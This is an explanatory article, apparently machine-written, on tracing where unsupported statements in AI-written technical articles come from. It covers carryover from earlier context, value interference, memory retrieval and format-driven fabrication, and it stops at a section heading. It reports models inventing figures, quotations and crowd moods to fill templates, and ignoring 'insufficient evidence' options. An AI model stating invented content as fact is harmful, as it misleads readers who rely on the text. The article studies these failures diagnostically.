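# Hallucination or contamination from earlier context: how to tell where the content of an AI-written technical article came from

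## Where can a statement in an AI-written article come from?

A large language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, each time choosing a likely continuation of the text before it. People often use such models to turn a technical document, such as a product specification, into an article. The article can contain statements that are not in the document. The model sometimes makes these statements up, but it may also have picked them up from a different document that it handled earlier in the same session, or learned them in training and got them right. Readers tend to call these statements hallucinations and assume that the model made them up.

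Contamination usually means content carried into an article from an earlier article or from other text that does not belong to the task. (Machine-learning researchers also use the word for a different problem, test questions leaking into a model's training data.) Contamination and invention require different fixes. An invented figure is a reason to check the model's other figures, while a figure left over from another client's document is a reason to clear the session and perhaps to look for other carried-over content.

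### One sequence of text

The context is all the text a model receives when it writes. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a documentation page for its Claude models, compares the context to a working memory and distinguishes it from the much larger body of text used to train the model. The context usually holds much more than the source and the request. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* lists system instructions (standing orders from whoever runs the application), tools, external data and the message history as parts of the context.

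A language model receives attachments and earlier messages as one string, even though they look separate on a screen. Hugging Face's guide *Chat templates* explains how software converts a list of messages, each with a role such as "user" or "assistant", into a single sequence of tokens, often with special tokens that mark the structure of the chat. The model only continues this sequence. The markers are a convention, and even two chat models built on the same base model, Mistral-7B, use different ones. If the software leaves out the marker that opens the assistant's turn, a model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

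Old messages are in the sequence because the application sends them again. Anthropic describes its Messages API, the interface through which applications reach Claude, as stateless by default, so the application sends the full conversation history with every request. If someone asks for one article in the morning and another in the afternoon, in the same conversation, the second request includes the first article unless the application trims or summarises the history.

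Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, write the arrangement as a formula. In plainer notation, the model chooses each token of its response according to the probability

$$P(\text{next token} \mid \text{context units} + \text{prompt} + \text{response so far}),$$

where the plus signs mean "joined end to end" and the context units may be retrieved documents, examples or earlier dialogue. Multiplying these probabilities, one for each token, gives the probability of the whole response. Each of them depends on all the context units, on the prompt, and on the part of the response that the model has already written. No term in the formula singles out one context unit as the legitimate source. An application can of course add a label ("the following document is the source"), and Anthropic recommends tags or headings to mark off the parts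 of a prompt. But a label is more text in the same sequence. It makes the right document more likely to prevail and does not wall off the others.

### Four origins

A fictional example will make the possibilities concrete. A message queue is software that stores messages from one program until another program collects them. Earlier in a session, a model wrote an article about a queue named Alder, which keeps messages for 72 hours, accepts messages of up to 4 MB and uses Raft, a consensus algorithm (a procedure by which several servers agree on the same sequence of records, even if some of them fail). The user now supplies a document about another queue, Birch. According to this document Birch keeps messages for 24 hours and also uses Raft. The document gives no limit on message size. The model's article on Birch contains these five statements:

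| Statement in the new article | In the Birch document | In the Alder article | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birch keeps messages for 24 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours | supplied source |
| Birch limits messages to 4 MB | nothing | 4 MB | earlier article |
| Birch uses Raft | Raft | Raft | either, or both |
| Birch handles 1.2 million messages a second | nothing | nothing | fabrication |
| Raft elects its leader by majority vote | nothing | nothing | parametric knowledge |

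The last column is true by stipulation. A reader of a real article has at best the first three and must infer the fourth.

The *supplied source* is the document the user wants the article to be based on. An *earlier article* is a document that the model read or wrote before the current task and can still access. *Parametric knowledge* is what the model learned in training and can state without any document. It is named after the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. *Fabrication* is content that the model states as fact but that neither the available documents nor reliable knowledge supports.

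Research often uses a coarser division. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (Brink, Boer and Ulmer, 2026) distinguishes contextual knowledge, which comes from the prompt or from retrieved evidence, from parametric knowledge, which comes from the model's weights. The paper examines whether the model relied on the source the user intended, which is close to the question here. Two categories are too few for an article written in a long session, because the 24 hours and the 4 MB are both contextual but only one of them belongs in the article.

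Parametric knowledge and fabrication are hard to tell apart for a different reason, which is that both come from the same weights. The majority vote and the 1.2 million messages differ in whether the model has reliable knowledge behind the sentence, and reliability is a matter of degree. To test whether a model knows a name, Brink and colleagues ask for it in three prompt formats without showing the model the passage, and count it as known if the model produces it in any of them. Models with 7 to 8 billion parameters recalled roughly half of the names sampled from Wikipedia. A correct sentence that one model writes from knowledge can therefore be a lucky guess when another model writes it.

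A statement's origin also doesn't determine whether it is true. The 4 MB limit is true of Alder but may be false of Birch. If Birch accepts only 1 MB, a developer who trusts the article will send messages that the queue rejects. The statement would be true if Birch happened to have the same limit, but the model would still have recycled it from Alder. Statements from the other origins can also be true or false. The Birch document may be out of date, as may what the model learned in training, and an invented throughput figure could be right by luck.

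Origin is still relevant to accuracy. In experiments by Brink and colleagues, error rates rose by up to 70% when models answered from the wrong knowledge source, though an answer from the right source could still be wrong. The same paper opens with an airline's chatbot promising a customer 90 days to claim a bereavement fare, under a rule that never existed. The scene is based on a real case in which Air Canada was found liable. Checking the airline's policy would show that such an answer is false, but not whether the 90 days came from another document in the context or from the model's weights. The airline would need to know that to fix the chatbot.

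### What "hallucination" covers

Researchers most often use "hallucination" to describe a mismatch between a text and its source. The standard definition, from Ji, Lee and colleagues' *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022), is generated content that is nonsensical or unfaithful to the source content provided. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) traces the idea to machine translation, where researchers applied the word to translations that had nothing to do with the original sentence. Researchers working on summarisation then extended it to any passage that the input document does not support, even if the passage is true.

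Under this definition the 4 MB limit is a hallucination because the Birch document does not support it, even though the model copied the figure correctly from another real document. Ji and colleagues treat a similar case the same way. Other researchers had shown that language models can reproduce real email addresses and telephone numbers from their training data, and the survey counts this as a form of hallucination because the information is absent from the source input.

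A person or program given only the article and the Birch document therefore cannot tell recycled content from invented content. The checker will pass the 24 hours and Raft, and will flag the 4 MB, the 1.2 million messages and the majority vote without distinguishing their three different origins. Checking more carefully or with a better model will not help, because the checker cannot see what the Alder article contained or whether it existed. A pass also doesn't prove that a statement came from the Birch document, since the model may have written "Raft" because it had just written about Alder.

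A checker given the whole conversation as its source can miss contamination from earlier context. Ji and colleagues note that the source depends on the task. In summarisation it is the text to be summarised, while in dialogue it is the conversation history, outside knowledge, or both. An article written in a chat session fits either description. If the task is treated as dialogue, the Alder article is part of the source, and a careless check would find "4 MB" there and accept the statement.

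#### Intrinsic and extrinsic

Researchers have long divided hallucinations into two kinds. As Ji and colleagues define them, an *intrinsic* hallucination contradicts the source, as when a summary says the first Ebola vaccine was approved in 2021 but the source says 2019. An *extrinsic* hallucination is one that the source neither supports nor contradicts, such as a sentence about Chinese vaccine trials in the summary of an article that never mentions them. A later survey, *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), keeps these definitions and notes that extrinsic content is often accurate.

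Classifying hallucinations as intrinsic or extrinsic helps sort errors but does little to show where they came from. All three flagged statements about Birch are extrinsic. If the new article had listed Birch's retention as 72 hours, that error would have been intrinsic, because it contradicts the 24 hours in the source. But it would have come from the same Alder article as the 4 MB figure, which is extrinsic.

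An older example shows that one sentence can contain details of different origins. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) reproduces a model's one-sentence summary of a BBC report on Zac Goldsmith's selection as the Conservative candidate for mayor of London. The summary correctly dated the election to 2016 but called the candidate "Zac Goldwin", a name no Conservative MP has. Neither detail was in the report, so both are extrinsic. The date looks like knowledge from training, and the name looks like fabrication. Maynez and colleagues also had people judge summaries of 500 articles. More than 70% of the summaries contained hallucinations, and over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were wrong. These figures describe small models from 2020 and are little guide to the rates of current ones, but the Goldwin sentence is still a good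 reason to examine an article one statement at a time, where a statement is a single checkable assertion.

Papers differ in how they define intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination. Maynez and colleagues call a hallucination intrinsic when the model misuses information that is present in the document. By that test a 72-hour retention for Birch would arguably be extrinsic, because the figure is not in the Birch document. *HalluLens* (2025) reserves "extrinsic" for content inconsistent with the model's training data, so the sentence about majority votes is no longer a hallucination, provided that the training data describe Raft correctly. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) also ties the extrinsic kind to training data and the intrinsic kind to the context. In its example of an intrinsic hallucination, the context gives 2001 as the year Google was founded and the model answers 1998, which is true. For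 an article written from a supplied source, the definitions of Ji and colleagues are the easiest to apply, since they require only the source and the article.

### Support and causal contribution

Asking where a statement came from can mean asking which document supports it or which document led the model to write it. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, observed that two research communities were using "attribution" for these two different things, and called the first corroborative attribution and the second contributive attribution.

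*Corroborative attribution* links a statement to documents that support it by saying or implying it. Worledge and colleagues list three common tests of support: the document contains the statement word for word, contains a paraphrase with the same truth conditions, or entails the statement, meaning that the statement follows from the document. None of these tests involves the model, so the same documents would support the statement if a different model or a person had written it.

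*Contributive attribution* concerns causal contribution: how much the presence of a document changed the model's tendency to write the statement. This is a counterfactual notion, and it is always relative to a particular model. Worledge and colleagues define it first for training data, by comparison with a model trained without the document in question. In their example a model gives the diameter of the moon as 3,475 kilometres. If the model trained without some document answers "at least 3,000 kilometres", the document contributed to the answer. If it answers "3,475,000 meters", the document did not, because the content is unchanged. (This is one of two versions they offer; the other looks at the change in the model's loss, a measure of prediction error, and ignores meaning.) An appendix carries the idea over to documents in the context, where the comparison needs no retraining: what would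 the model have written if the document had not been there? For a statement $s$, a context $C$ and a document $d$ within it, the contribution of $d$ is large when

$$p(s \mid C) \gg p(s \mid C \text{ without } d).$$

Support and contribution can each occur without the other. The Alder article led the model to write that Birch limits messages to 4 MB, but it supports only a claim about Alder, and no other document supports the statement about Birch. The supplied source can also contribute to a statement without supporting it. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024), which presents a method for measuring contribution by removing parts of the context, describes a model that misreads a passage. In that case, a search for support may find nothing, while a search for causes would lead to the misread passage.

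A document can also support a statement without contributing to it. Suppose the Birch document had included a line on how Raft elects its leader. The line would support the fifth statement, but the model might well have written the same sentence without it, from what it learned in training.

"Birch uses Raft" is the hardest of the five statements to trace. The Birch document supports it, so an editor who cares only about accuracy relative to the source can leave it in. But comparing the texts cannot show whether the model took it from the Birch document, the Alder article or both, because the word "Raft" would look the same in each case.

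## How does an earlier article get into a later one?

The 4 MB limit can pass from the Alder article to the Birch article only if it is in the context when the model writes about Birch. A deployed model's weights normally stay the same while people use it, so the model has no other record of what it wrote an hour ago. The limit may be in the context because the Alder article is still in the conversation, because a memory system saved a note about Alder and later retrieved it, or because the software attached the wrong file. Starting a new conversation removes the old article, but it doesn't delete the saved note or stop the software from attaching the wrong file.

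### Text still in the conversation

Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, studied what a model's earlier answers do to its later ones. They took 350 real conversations of five to ten rounds from two public collections, WildChat and ShareLM. Four models (GPT-5.2 and three smaller open models) then answered the later turns again with different amounts of history. Under *full context* the model received every earlier message. Huang and colleagues compared this with four reduced versions:

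- *Summarized*: the user's messages stay, and a one-sentence summary replaces each earlier answer.
- *Last turn only*: the model sees the latest exchange and the new request.
- *Assistant omitted*: the user's messages stay, and a placeholder replaces each earlier answer.
- *Delete everything*: the model sees only the new request.

A GPT-5 judge compared the responses for quality and for staying on topic. Summaries and the last turn alone roughly matched or beat full context on staying on topic for all four models, and on quality for three of the four. (Huang and colleagues treated gaps of up to ten percentage points between confidence intervals as negligible.) Omitting the earlier answers matched full context on staying on topic for two models and on quality for one. Deleting everything was worse for every model on both measures. Reduced context often worked as well as full context partly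 because 36.4% of the later requests were self-contained. A request for a second article, made with a new document attached, is usually self-contained too, so keeping the first article in context helps little.

In one case, a user asked for a function that splits a table of testimonies into segments, then asked for a different function three turns later. When the model had the full history, it reused almost all of the old code and never wrote the new function. When it had summaries instead, it wrote what the user had asked for. The summary of the original 36,000-character answer kept the idea but left out the code.

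The assistant-omitted version removes what the model wrote but keeps what the user sent, so it would not fully protect the Birch article. If the user pasted Alder's specification into the chat, the 4 MB figure is still in the context.

### Context pollution

Huang and colleagues use the term *context pollution* for errors, invented facts and stylistic habits that spread from a model's earlier answers into later ones. To see how common it is, they had Claude Haiku 4.5 read 729 responses by GPT-5.2 in 150 WildChat conversations. Haiku flagged 104 of the responses (14.3%), and 59 of the conversations (39.3%) contained at least one flagged response. The table gives their five categories and the results of a follow-up test that replaced the earlier answers with unrelated filler text. The category counts add up to 103, not 104.

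| Category | What happens | Responses flagged | Flagged after filler replaced earlier answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent override | The model follows the story, assumptions or structure of an earlier answer instead of the new instruction | 39 | 0 |
| Code carryover | The model reuses earlier code that is wrong, or the syntax of an earlier language | 30 | 0 |
| Factual hallucination carryover | The model repeats a false fact from an earlier answer | 27 | 0 |
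| Reasoning trace carryover | The model repeats or amplifies an earlier wordy pattern of reasoning | 6 | not tested |
| Formula carryover | The model misapplies an earlier formula | 1 | not tested |

One of their examples resembles the case of the two articles about message queues. A user asked Qwen3 for a research paper on novels with child narrators. The paper it wrote included *The Bell Jar* and *The Handmaid's Tale*, which both have adult narrators. The user then supplied an essay on child narrators and asked for an abstract of it. The essay mentioned neither novel, but the abstract listed both among its key texts. When Huang and colleagues removed the earlier answers and had the model write the abstract again, the two novels did not appear. The abstract had repeated a mistake from the previous answer, but an editor who had only the essay and the abstract would probably assume that the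 model had made up the list while writing the abstract.

The error in a second example is harder to trace. A user asked GPT-5.2 about "Cash for Clunkers", an American car-scrappage programme, and gave a link that the model could not open, but it answered anyway. Later the user supplied a link to a paper by Mian and Sufi and asked for a summary. The model attributed the paper to Busse, Knittel and Zettelmeyer, who had written a different one. Huang and colleagues think the model had probably drawn on that other paper in its first answer. Without the earlier answers in the context, the model named no authors. This suggests that the earlier answers contributed to the error, but the names themselves may have come from training, and with only one comparison, the difference could be due to chance.

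Huang and colleagues define factual hallucination carryover, the category closest to the Birch problem, as the repetition of a *false* fact. It does not quite fit, because the 4 MB limit was true of Alder. One of their code examples is a closer match. GPT-5.2 wrote a function for UMAP, a method of plotting complex data in two dimensions, with a distance setting that suited UMAP. When the user asked for another method, t-SNE, the model kept the setting, which Huang and colleagues describe as incompatible with the t-SNE code. They label this code carryover, but it is the same error as the one with the 4 MB limit, because the model applied a value that was correct for one subject to another of the same kind.

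### The filler test

Long contexts can make models less accurate in general, so Huang and colleagues tested whether length alone could explain the errors in the 96 flagged responses in the three largest categories. They replaced every earlier answer with filler of the same length, taken from random Wikipedia passages or, for the code cases, random Python code. GPT-5.2 then answered again, and the same judge found no pollution in any of the 96 new responses. Huang and colleagues concluded that the content of the earlier answers drives pollution more than the length of the context does. In one of the new responses, GPT-5.2 apologised for the filler as if it had written it, saying that "something clearly went wrong in my earlier replies".

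This result is weaker than it looks because a model assigned the labels, and its average confidence in the positive ones was only about 0.75. Huang and colleagues checked some of the flagged responses by hand, which can catch false positives but not cases the model missed.

A second problem is that a model's answers vary from one run to the next, so some of the 96 responses may have come out clean on a second attempt with the *same* history. Rerunning them with the history unchanged would show how many the judge flags again. Huang and colleagues describe no such rerun, so the size of the filler's effect is unknown. Luck is still a poor explanation for a fall to zero. If the flags had been pure noise, falling at random on 13% of responses (96 of 729), a rerun would be expected to produce about 13 new flags among the 96, and the probability of none would be roughly one in a million.

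The more serious problem is that Huang and colleagues do not say whether the judge in the filler test saw the original conversation or the one with filler. The judge had to compare a response with the conversation and decide whether it had picked up something harmful from an *earlier answer*. If the judge saw the filler, it would have had no UMAP code to match with a response that still had the wrong distance setting, and little reason to call the error carryover. Part of the drop would then follow from the definition of pollution. The test would be more convincing if the judge had counted all errors, whatever their source.

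Another of their experiments avoids these difficulties because the right answers were known in advance. They gave models 103 arithmetic word problems a piece at a time, and accuracy partly recovered when they left out the model's earlier answers. One problem concerned an 80-foot tree to be cut into planks. Qwen3-4B assumed, without being told, that the trunk was 10 inches across, and calculated a volume. It used that volume for four more turns and arrived at $97.80. Without its earlier answers, it got the correct $96. This experiment is better evidence that a model's own earlier text can cause later mistakes, because it tested every problem with and without the earlier answers, not just the problems that had gone wrong.

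### Interference between similar values

Psychologists call it *proactive interference* when something learned earlier disrupts the recall of something learned later, and *retroactive interference* when something learned later disrupts the recall of something learned earlier. If Alder's 72 hours appeared in the article on Birch, that would resemble proactive interference. If the user then asked for a correction to the Alder article and the model wrote Birch's 24 hours in it, that would resemble retroactive interference.

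Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, tested proactive interference with a task they call PI-LLM. The model reads a stream of updates to 46 variables, such as "visual art: Pollock" and later "visual art: Basquiat", then has to give the latest value of each variable. Each variable received between 3 and 400 values, in shuffled order. Accuracy fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of updates, so each doubling lowered it by about the same amount. Larger models declined more slowly. Most wrong answers were earlier values of the right variable. Accuracy also fell when Wang and Sun held the input length constant, which means that competition between the values lowered accuracy independently of length. Telling the models to forget or ignore the earlier values helped only slightly.

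In *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, Chattaraj and Raj (2026) tested 39 models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Opus, for both kinds of interference. Each model read the same kind of stream, again with 46 categories, and had to give either the first value in each category or the latest. Average accuracy was about 94% for both with 3 values per category, but with 300 it fell to 25% for the first value and 3% for the latest. All 39 models did better on the first value, though the size of the gap varied widely. On a scale up to about 188, Claude 4.5 Opus scored 178 for first values and 170 for latest ones, while OpenAI's o1 scored 186 and 22.

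Their classification of the errors helps distinguish recycled content from invented content. Among 9,753 wrong answers to the question about the latest value, 56.1% were earlier values from the same category, and in 42.5% the model produced no value. Only 0.2% were values that had appeared nowhere in the stream. More than 97% of the incorrect retrievals showed no sign of uncertainty. So when a context contains many plausible candidates, a wrong value is much more likely to be recycled than invented, and its wording is unlikely to show that it is wrong.

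*When Context Changes* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, September 2026) looked at which wrong value a model gives and why. It calls the return of an old value *stale binding*. Of Qwen2.5-7B's 333 wrong answers in a simple overwriting task, 331 were old values of the variable in question, two were other values from the context, and none was invented. On prompts of the same length without overwriting, the model was almost always right.

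Newer models handle the simple version well. After 256 old values, GPT-4o returned an old one on 32 of 36 prompts, even when allowed to reason briefly, while GPT-5 and Gemini got all 36 right. Guo and colleagues then made the task harder by asking what a particular slot contained at the end of a log of 2,048 operations in a warehouse or a software release process. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18, although nine of Opus's responses hit the output limit before finishing. Both models answered all 40 correctly when given a plain statement of the final state. The failures on the long logs have more to do with working through a long chain of dependent changes than with mixing up two documents, so they are weaker evidence about articles than the results of the simple task.

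The studies differ on which old value comes back. Chattaraj and Raj found that wrong answers tended to come from early in the stream when there were few updates, and from nearer the middle when there were many. Guo and colleagues found that the most recent old value was overrepresented. They attribute the difference to how the two tests were set up. So in a session with several earlier articles, an editor can't assume that a stray figure came from the one just before.

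Repetition also matters. In dialogues about a user's preferences, Guo and colleagues had the user mention an old preference again shortly before the question. Qwen2.5-7B then answered with an old preference in 75.5% to 94.5% of cases. When the user explicitly described the old preference as out of date, the rate fell to 25.5%. By analogy, a request such as "write this up like the Alder piece, the one with the 72-hour retention" could make the old figure more likely to appear in the new article, because it puts that figure next to the new task.

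### Why articles of the same type are easy to mix

A model uses *attention* to draw on earlier text. At each step it gives every earlier position a score for how well that position matches what it is currently looking for, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and combines the information from those positions according to their weights. Guo and colleagues analysed a simplified model with a single layer, in which the probability of copying a value equals the attention weight on it. If the current value has score $s_c$ and there are $k$ old values with scores $s_1, \dots, s_k$, then

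$$\frac{P(\text{current value})}{P(\text{any old value})} = \frac{e^{s_c/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} e^{s_j/T}},$$

where $T$ controls how sharply the weights respond to differences in score.

Suppose $T$ is 1, the current value scores 2 and each old value scores 1. Against one old value, the current value is chosen about 73% of the time. Against four, it is chosen about 40% of the time, even though it still has the highest single score. Each added old value lowers the current value's chance of being chosen without changing its score. Guo and colleagues also show that a value closer to the end of the text does not necessarily score higher.

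Suppose the model has written "Birch keeps messages for". A retention period should come next, and the context contains two. Both are numbers of hours that follow similar words, probably under similar headings, and they differ mainly in the product name attached to them. If the earlier article had been a restaurant review, it would have contained nothing much like a retention period. This applies the one-layer analysis to a case that Guo and colleagues did not test, but it would explain why two articles written to the same template are a particular risk.

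Measurements inside real models support the idea that a model can give an old value even when the current one is present in its internal state. Guo and colleagues studied cases where Qwen2.5-7B and a Llama model gave an old value, and trained a simple classifier to read the current value from the model's internal state. On average, the classifier gave the current value a probability of more than 80%, compared with 3% to 6% when they shuffled the labels. In Qwen, the share of attention going to old values was 19.4 percentage points higher on these failures than on correct answers.

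They also intervened by raising the attention scores of the current value and lowering those of the old ones. Accuracy rose from 16% to 95% in Qwen2.5-3B and from 42% to 89% in Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 40.5% to 41.7% in Qwen2.5-14B. This shows that attention can determine the answer in some models, but the procedure isn't a ready-made fix because it has to be given the current value in advance. The model may therefore still write 72 even when an editor can find "24 hours" in the Birch document.

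### How far lists of values are from whole articles

Whether these results carry over to articles depends partly on whether the model treats Alder's retention period and Birch's as the same variable. If it does, the results suggest that it will confuse the two values. Confusion would be much less likely if the variables were as distinct as "visual art" and "tools", since values from a different category made up only 0.7% of the errors about latest values in Chattaraj and Raj's study. The two retention periods fall somewhere in between, because they are the same attribute of different products. The variables in Guo and colleagues' dialogues are slightly more alike than "visual art" and "tools", since they are all preferences, about meals, music and learning. When the user had mentioned a different preference just before the question, and had not repeated the old value of the one being asked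 about, Qwen2.5-7B answered with the wrong variable in 16.5% of cases. So at least small models do sometimes confuse one variable with another.

These tests also always include a correct answer, as does the choice between 24 and 72 hours. The 4 MB case has none, because the Birch document gives no limit. If the article's template has a line for maximum message size, the only figure of the right kind in the context is Alder's. The model could still leave the limit out or write a different figure from its weights. Interference experiments don't measure how often a model fills such a gap. The abstract with the two stray novels comes closer, but it is a single example.

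In other ways an article is an easier case, because a session may contain one or two earlier articles instead of hundreds of updates, and each article names its product repeatedly. But nobody asks the model directly about each value. It selects which details to include in a long text, and it has many opportunities to make mistakes.

None of the studies described here had a model write an article on each of two documents in turn and counted the details that carried over from the first to the second. Huang and colleagues' 14.3% can't replace that count because it comes from ordinary chats, where many requests build on earlier ones, and its largest category is responses that followed an earlier answer instead of the new instruction. The 27 factual carryovers, 3.7% of the responses, also come from chats, and their definition would exclude a figure that was true of Alder. The evidence shows that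 earlier text can change later text in the relevant way, but not how often this happens in articles.

### Influence without copied facts

Earlier work looked at broader effects of an unrelated history. Gupta, Sheth and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Task Interference*, had models do several examples of one task and then switched to another. They measured sensitivity to the switch as

$$\tau = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{P(r^* \mid u)}{P(r^* \mid u, h)}\right],$$

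where $u$ is the new request, $h$ is the history and $r^*$ is the answer the model would give with no history. A positive value means that, on average, the history makes the model less likely to give that answer. This is close to the idea of causal contribution, applied to a whole history instead of one document.

They also measured accuracy, with mixed results. After six examples of news summarisation, accuracy on algebra questions fell by 22.6% (±7.3) for Mistral-7B and by 19.3% for Llama-2-7B. GPT-3.5's fell by 10.4%, which is within its margin of error of 11.3. After six film reviews, Mistral's accuracy on the same questions rose by 12.2%. The degree of difference between the two tasks explained little of the variation. These are old models, and a wrong answer to an algebra question is not evidence that anything from the news stories had entered it. The study was an early demonstration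 that a finished task can go on affecting the next one.

Other researchers have found that a word in the prompt can influence a text without appearing in it, an effect Gonen and colleagues named *semantic leakage*. Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, tested whether models can prevent it. They gave each model a secret word, told it not to reveal or hint at the word, and asked for a short story. A second model then saw two stories and had to pick the one written with that word, so random guessing would be right half the time. None of the stories contained the secret word, but for five of the seven models tested, the second model picked correctly 64% to 79% of the time. When the word was "violin", for example, one model wrote about a slender stringed instrument in amber-coloured wood.

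When told to avoid every association with the word, most models overcorrected so much that the guesser picked the wrong story more often than chance. An instruction to ignore the Alder article might likewise have a detectable effect on what a model writes, though Holtzman and West did not test instructions about documents.

Their results for essays are more relevant to technical writing. When they asked five of the models for a five-paragraph essay on any topic, only Llama 4's essays revealed its secret word (71%). The other four models were close to chance, at 45% to 53%. Holtzman and West suggest that the fixed structure of an essay leaves less room for a stray theme. A technical article based on a specification usually leaves even less room, because the specification determines the topic and most of the contents, so a leftover theme is less of a worry than a leftover figure. But a whole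 earlier article is a much stronger influence than one secret word, and its outline or choice of comparisons can carry over even when the two articles share no facts.

### Stored memories and summaries

Some applications save information from one conversation for use in another. Typically, the system stores short notes and later adds the ones that look relevant to the model's context. A note may leave out something important. Suppose that after the Alder session a system saves "The queue keeps messages for 72 hours", which is true of Alder but doesn't name it. The next week, the user asks for an article on Birch, and the system retrieves the note because it is about message queues. Similarity between two articles can therefore cause mix-ups across conversations as well as within one.

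Summaries of a long conversation carry the same risk, even though they did well in Huang and colleagues' comparison. A one-sentence summary leaves out most of the details that could leak, but it may include a figure without naming the product it belongs to.

*MEMGUARD* (Ha, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines how stored memory goes wrong when different kinds are mixed: stable facts, particular events and rules of behaviour. In one example, a system has stored that ibuprofen can trigger symptoms in people with asthma, that a friend of the user took it for a headache and felt better, and that common painkillers are a sensible recommendation for headaches. When asked whether to take ibuprofen, the system may retrieve the friend's experience and the general recommendation but miss the asthma warning.

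Ha and colleagues traced errors on LoCoMo, a benchmark of long conversations, to the stage at which each one began. When the conversation did not contain enough evidence and the model should have declined to answer, 97.7% of the errors began when the system *wrote* the memory. A missing Birch size limit resembles this case. When the conversation did contain the answer but the model got it wrong, 63.8% of the errors began when the system *retrieved* memories, and a choice between 24 and 72 hours is closer to this. The method favours writing as the explanation, because it assigned each error to the earliest stage that failed, even if a later stage also failed.

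MemGuard breaks a conversation into small notes, each with a title, details, a time and one of three types. It stores each type separately, estimates which types it needs to answer a new question, and records links between related notes so it can still combine them. On HaluMem, a test of hallucination in memory systems, it reached 89.53% accuracy at avoiding hallucinations, a reported improvement of 28.27%. On LoCoMo, it was competitive with other systems while retrieving 21% fewer tokens of memory.

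Separating notes by type would do little to keep the two queues' notes apart. The retention periods for Alder and Birch are both stable facts, so they would go into the same store, where the system could tell them apart only if the notes included the product names. To keep articles separate, a system would also have to record which document or project each note came from and use that record when it retrieves notes. MemGuard's results concern contamination between types of memory, so they don't measure contamination between articles.

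### The wrong file

Sometimes an earlier document gets into an article because other software gave the model the wrong text, not because the model made a mistake. A program that processes a folder of specifications may fail to load Birch's file and send Alder's again. A cache may supply last year's version of the Birch document. A search index that covers every product may return a passage about Alder for a query about Birch.

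This can produce a different pattern of errors from a leftover conversation. If the program sends Alder's file in place of Birch's, most of the article's details will match Alder. If it sends both, the two files compete as described above, and only some details may be wrong. An outdated Birch file is harder to notice, because the product name is right and the figures were once correct. If last year's version gave a retention period of 12 hours, the new article might repeat that figure even though it appears in neither the current Birch document nor the Alder article. The application's record of what it sent to the model, if it kept one, would show where the figure came from.

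## Why does a model invent content when it has a source?

The claim that Birch handles 1.2 million messages a second cannot have come from the Alder article, because neither that article nor the Birch document gives a throughput figure. The Birch document may be good but not cover performance, while the outline for the AI-written article does.

Suppose the user's template has a section called "Performance". In technical articles, numbers usually follow a heading like that, so "Birch handles" is a likely way to start the section, and a rate in messages per second is likely to come next. The context has no such rate to copy, so the model produces one from its weights, probably similar in size to the rates in articles about other queues. The model could have started with "The document gives no throughput figures", but that sentence no longer follows naturally once it has written "Birch handles".

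### When the format requires an answer

Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, tested how much the requested format contributes to invented content. Thirteen models received inputs that could not answer the question, such as a viral post with 12,400 likes and no visible replies. For each question and input, Usman changed only the format of the answer. In free text, GPT-5.5 correctly answered 98% of the time that there was no reply data. When Usman asked for a form with required fields, ten of the thirteen models invented content every time, including moods for crowds and quotations from customers.

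The design explains part of this result. If a required field accepts only "positive", "negative" or "mixed", a model must either make a claim about the crowd's mood or break the format. But when Usman added an "insufficient evidence" option, all nine open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) ignored it. In a further test, software guaranteed that the option was available whenever a model filled in a field. Five open models never chose it in 203 trials on the three fields where the invention occurred, but chose it twelve times on a fourth field, where doing so conceded nothing.

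An ordinary heading is less restrictive than a form, because the model can write under the heading that the information is missing. A specification table with a row for "Maximum throughput" is more like Usman's forms.

*When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), a small pilot study, gave two models reference material that covered only some parts of each question. Claude Haiku 4.5 made an unsupported claim on 71% of the uncovered parts (140 of 196), and Llama 3.1 8B did so on 90% (161 of 178). Haiku's rate varied by subject, from 40% on family rights to 97% on job automation. Some of these unsupported claims may have been correct and based on what the models learned in training.

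Adding one sentence telling the models to stay within the material reduced the rates to 0% for Haiku and 6% for Llama. With this instruction, Llama also withheld an answer on 7% of the parts the material did cover. According to the pilot, the high default rates show what models do when they aren't told how to use the material, not that they are unable to stay within it.

Instructions were less effective in Usman's experiment, where four of six models still filled in a sentiment field despite a direct instruction not to infer sentiment. The two studies used different tasks and mostly different models, but together they suggest that "use only the document" is a weaker safeguard when the template also requires a throughput figure. Making that field optional would remove the conflict between the instruction and the template.

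### Summaries of topics that are not there

An older study, *From Single to Multi* (Belem, Maekawa and colleagues, 2024), found that models often wrote a summary with no relevant source material, even when they had explicit permission to decline. The researchers had five models summarise what sets of two to ten documents said about a particular topic. For 250 of the sets, they chose a related topic that none of the documents discussed, and told the models to write "No insights found" if nothing was relevant. GPT-3.5 Turbo still wrote a summary in up to 79% of cases and GPT-4o in up to 44%. Llama 3.1 70B did best, declining 71% of the time on news articles. Models generally declined less often as the number of documents grew.

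The study is better known for finding that up to 75% of the content of summaries was hallucinated. That figure counts any bullet point that did not match a list of expected points, so it does not mean that the models made up three quarters of what they wrote. Belem and colleagues also checked more than 700 bullet points by hand. In the summaries of news articles, outright fabrication accounted for 0% to 9% of each model's errors. Much more often, bullet points were too general to be useful, repetitive or about the wrong topic.

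This hand check covered only topics that the documents discussed, so it doesn't show what the models wrote about the absent ones. They may have used real content from elsewhere in the documents. Similarly, an article on Birch might have a "Performance" section about how Raft handles failed servers, which would be off topic but not invented.

These models are now old. GPT-5.5's 98% in free text and Haiku's 0% after one instruction are much better results, but the tasks differ too much to measure the improvement.

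### A study of 172 billion tokens

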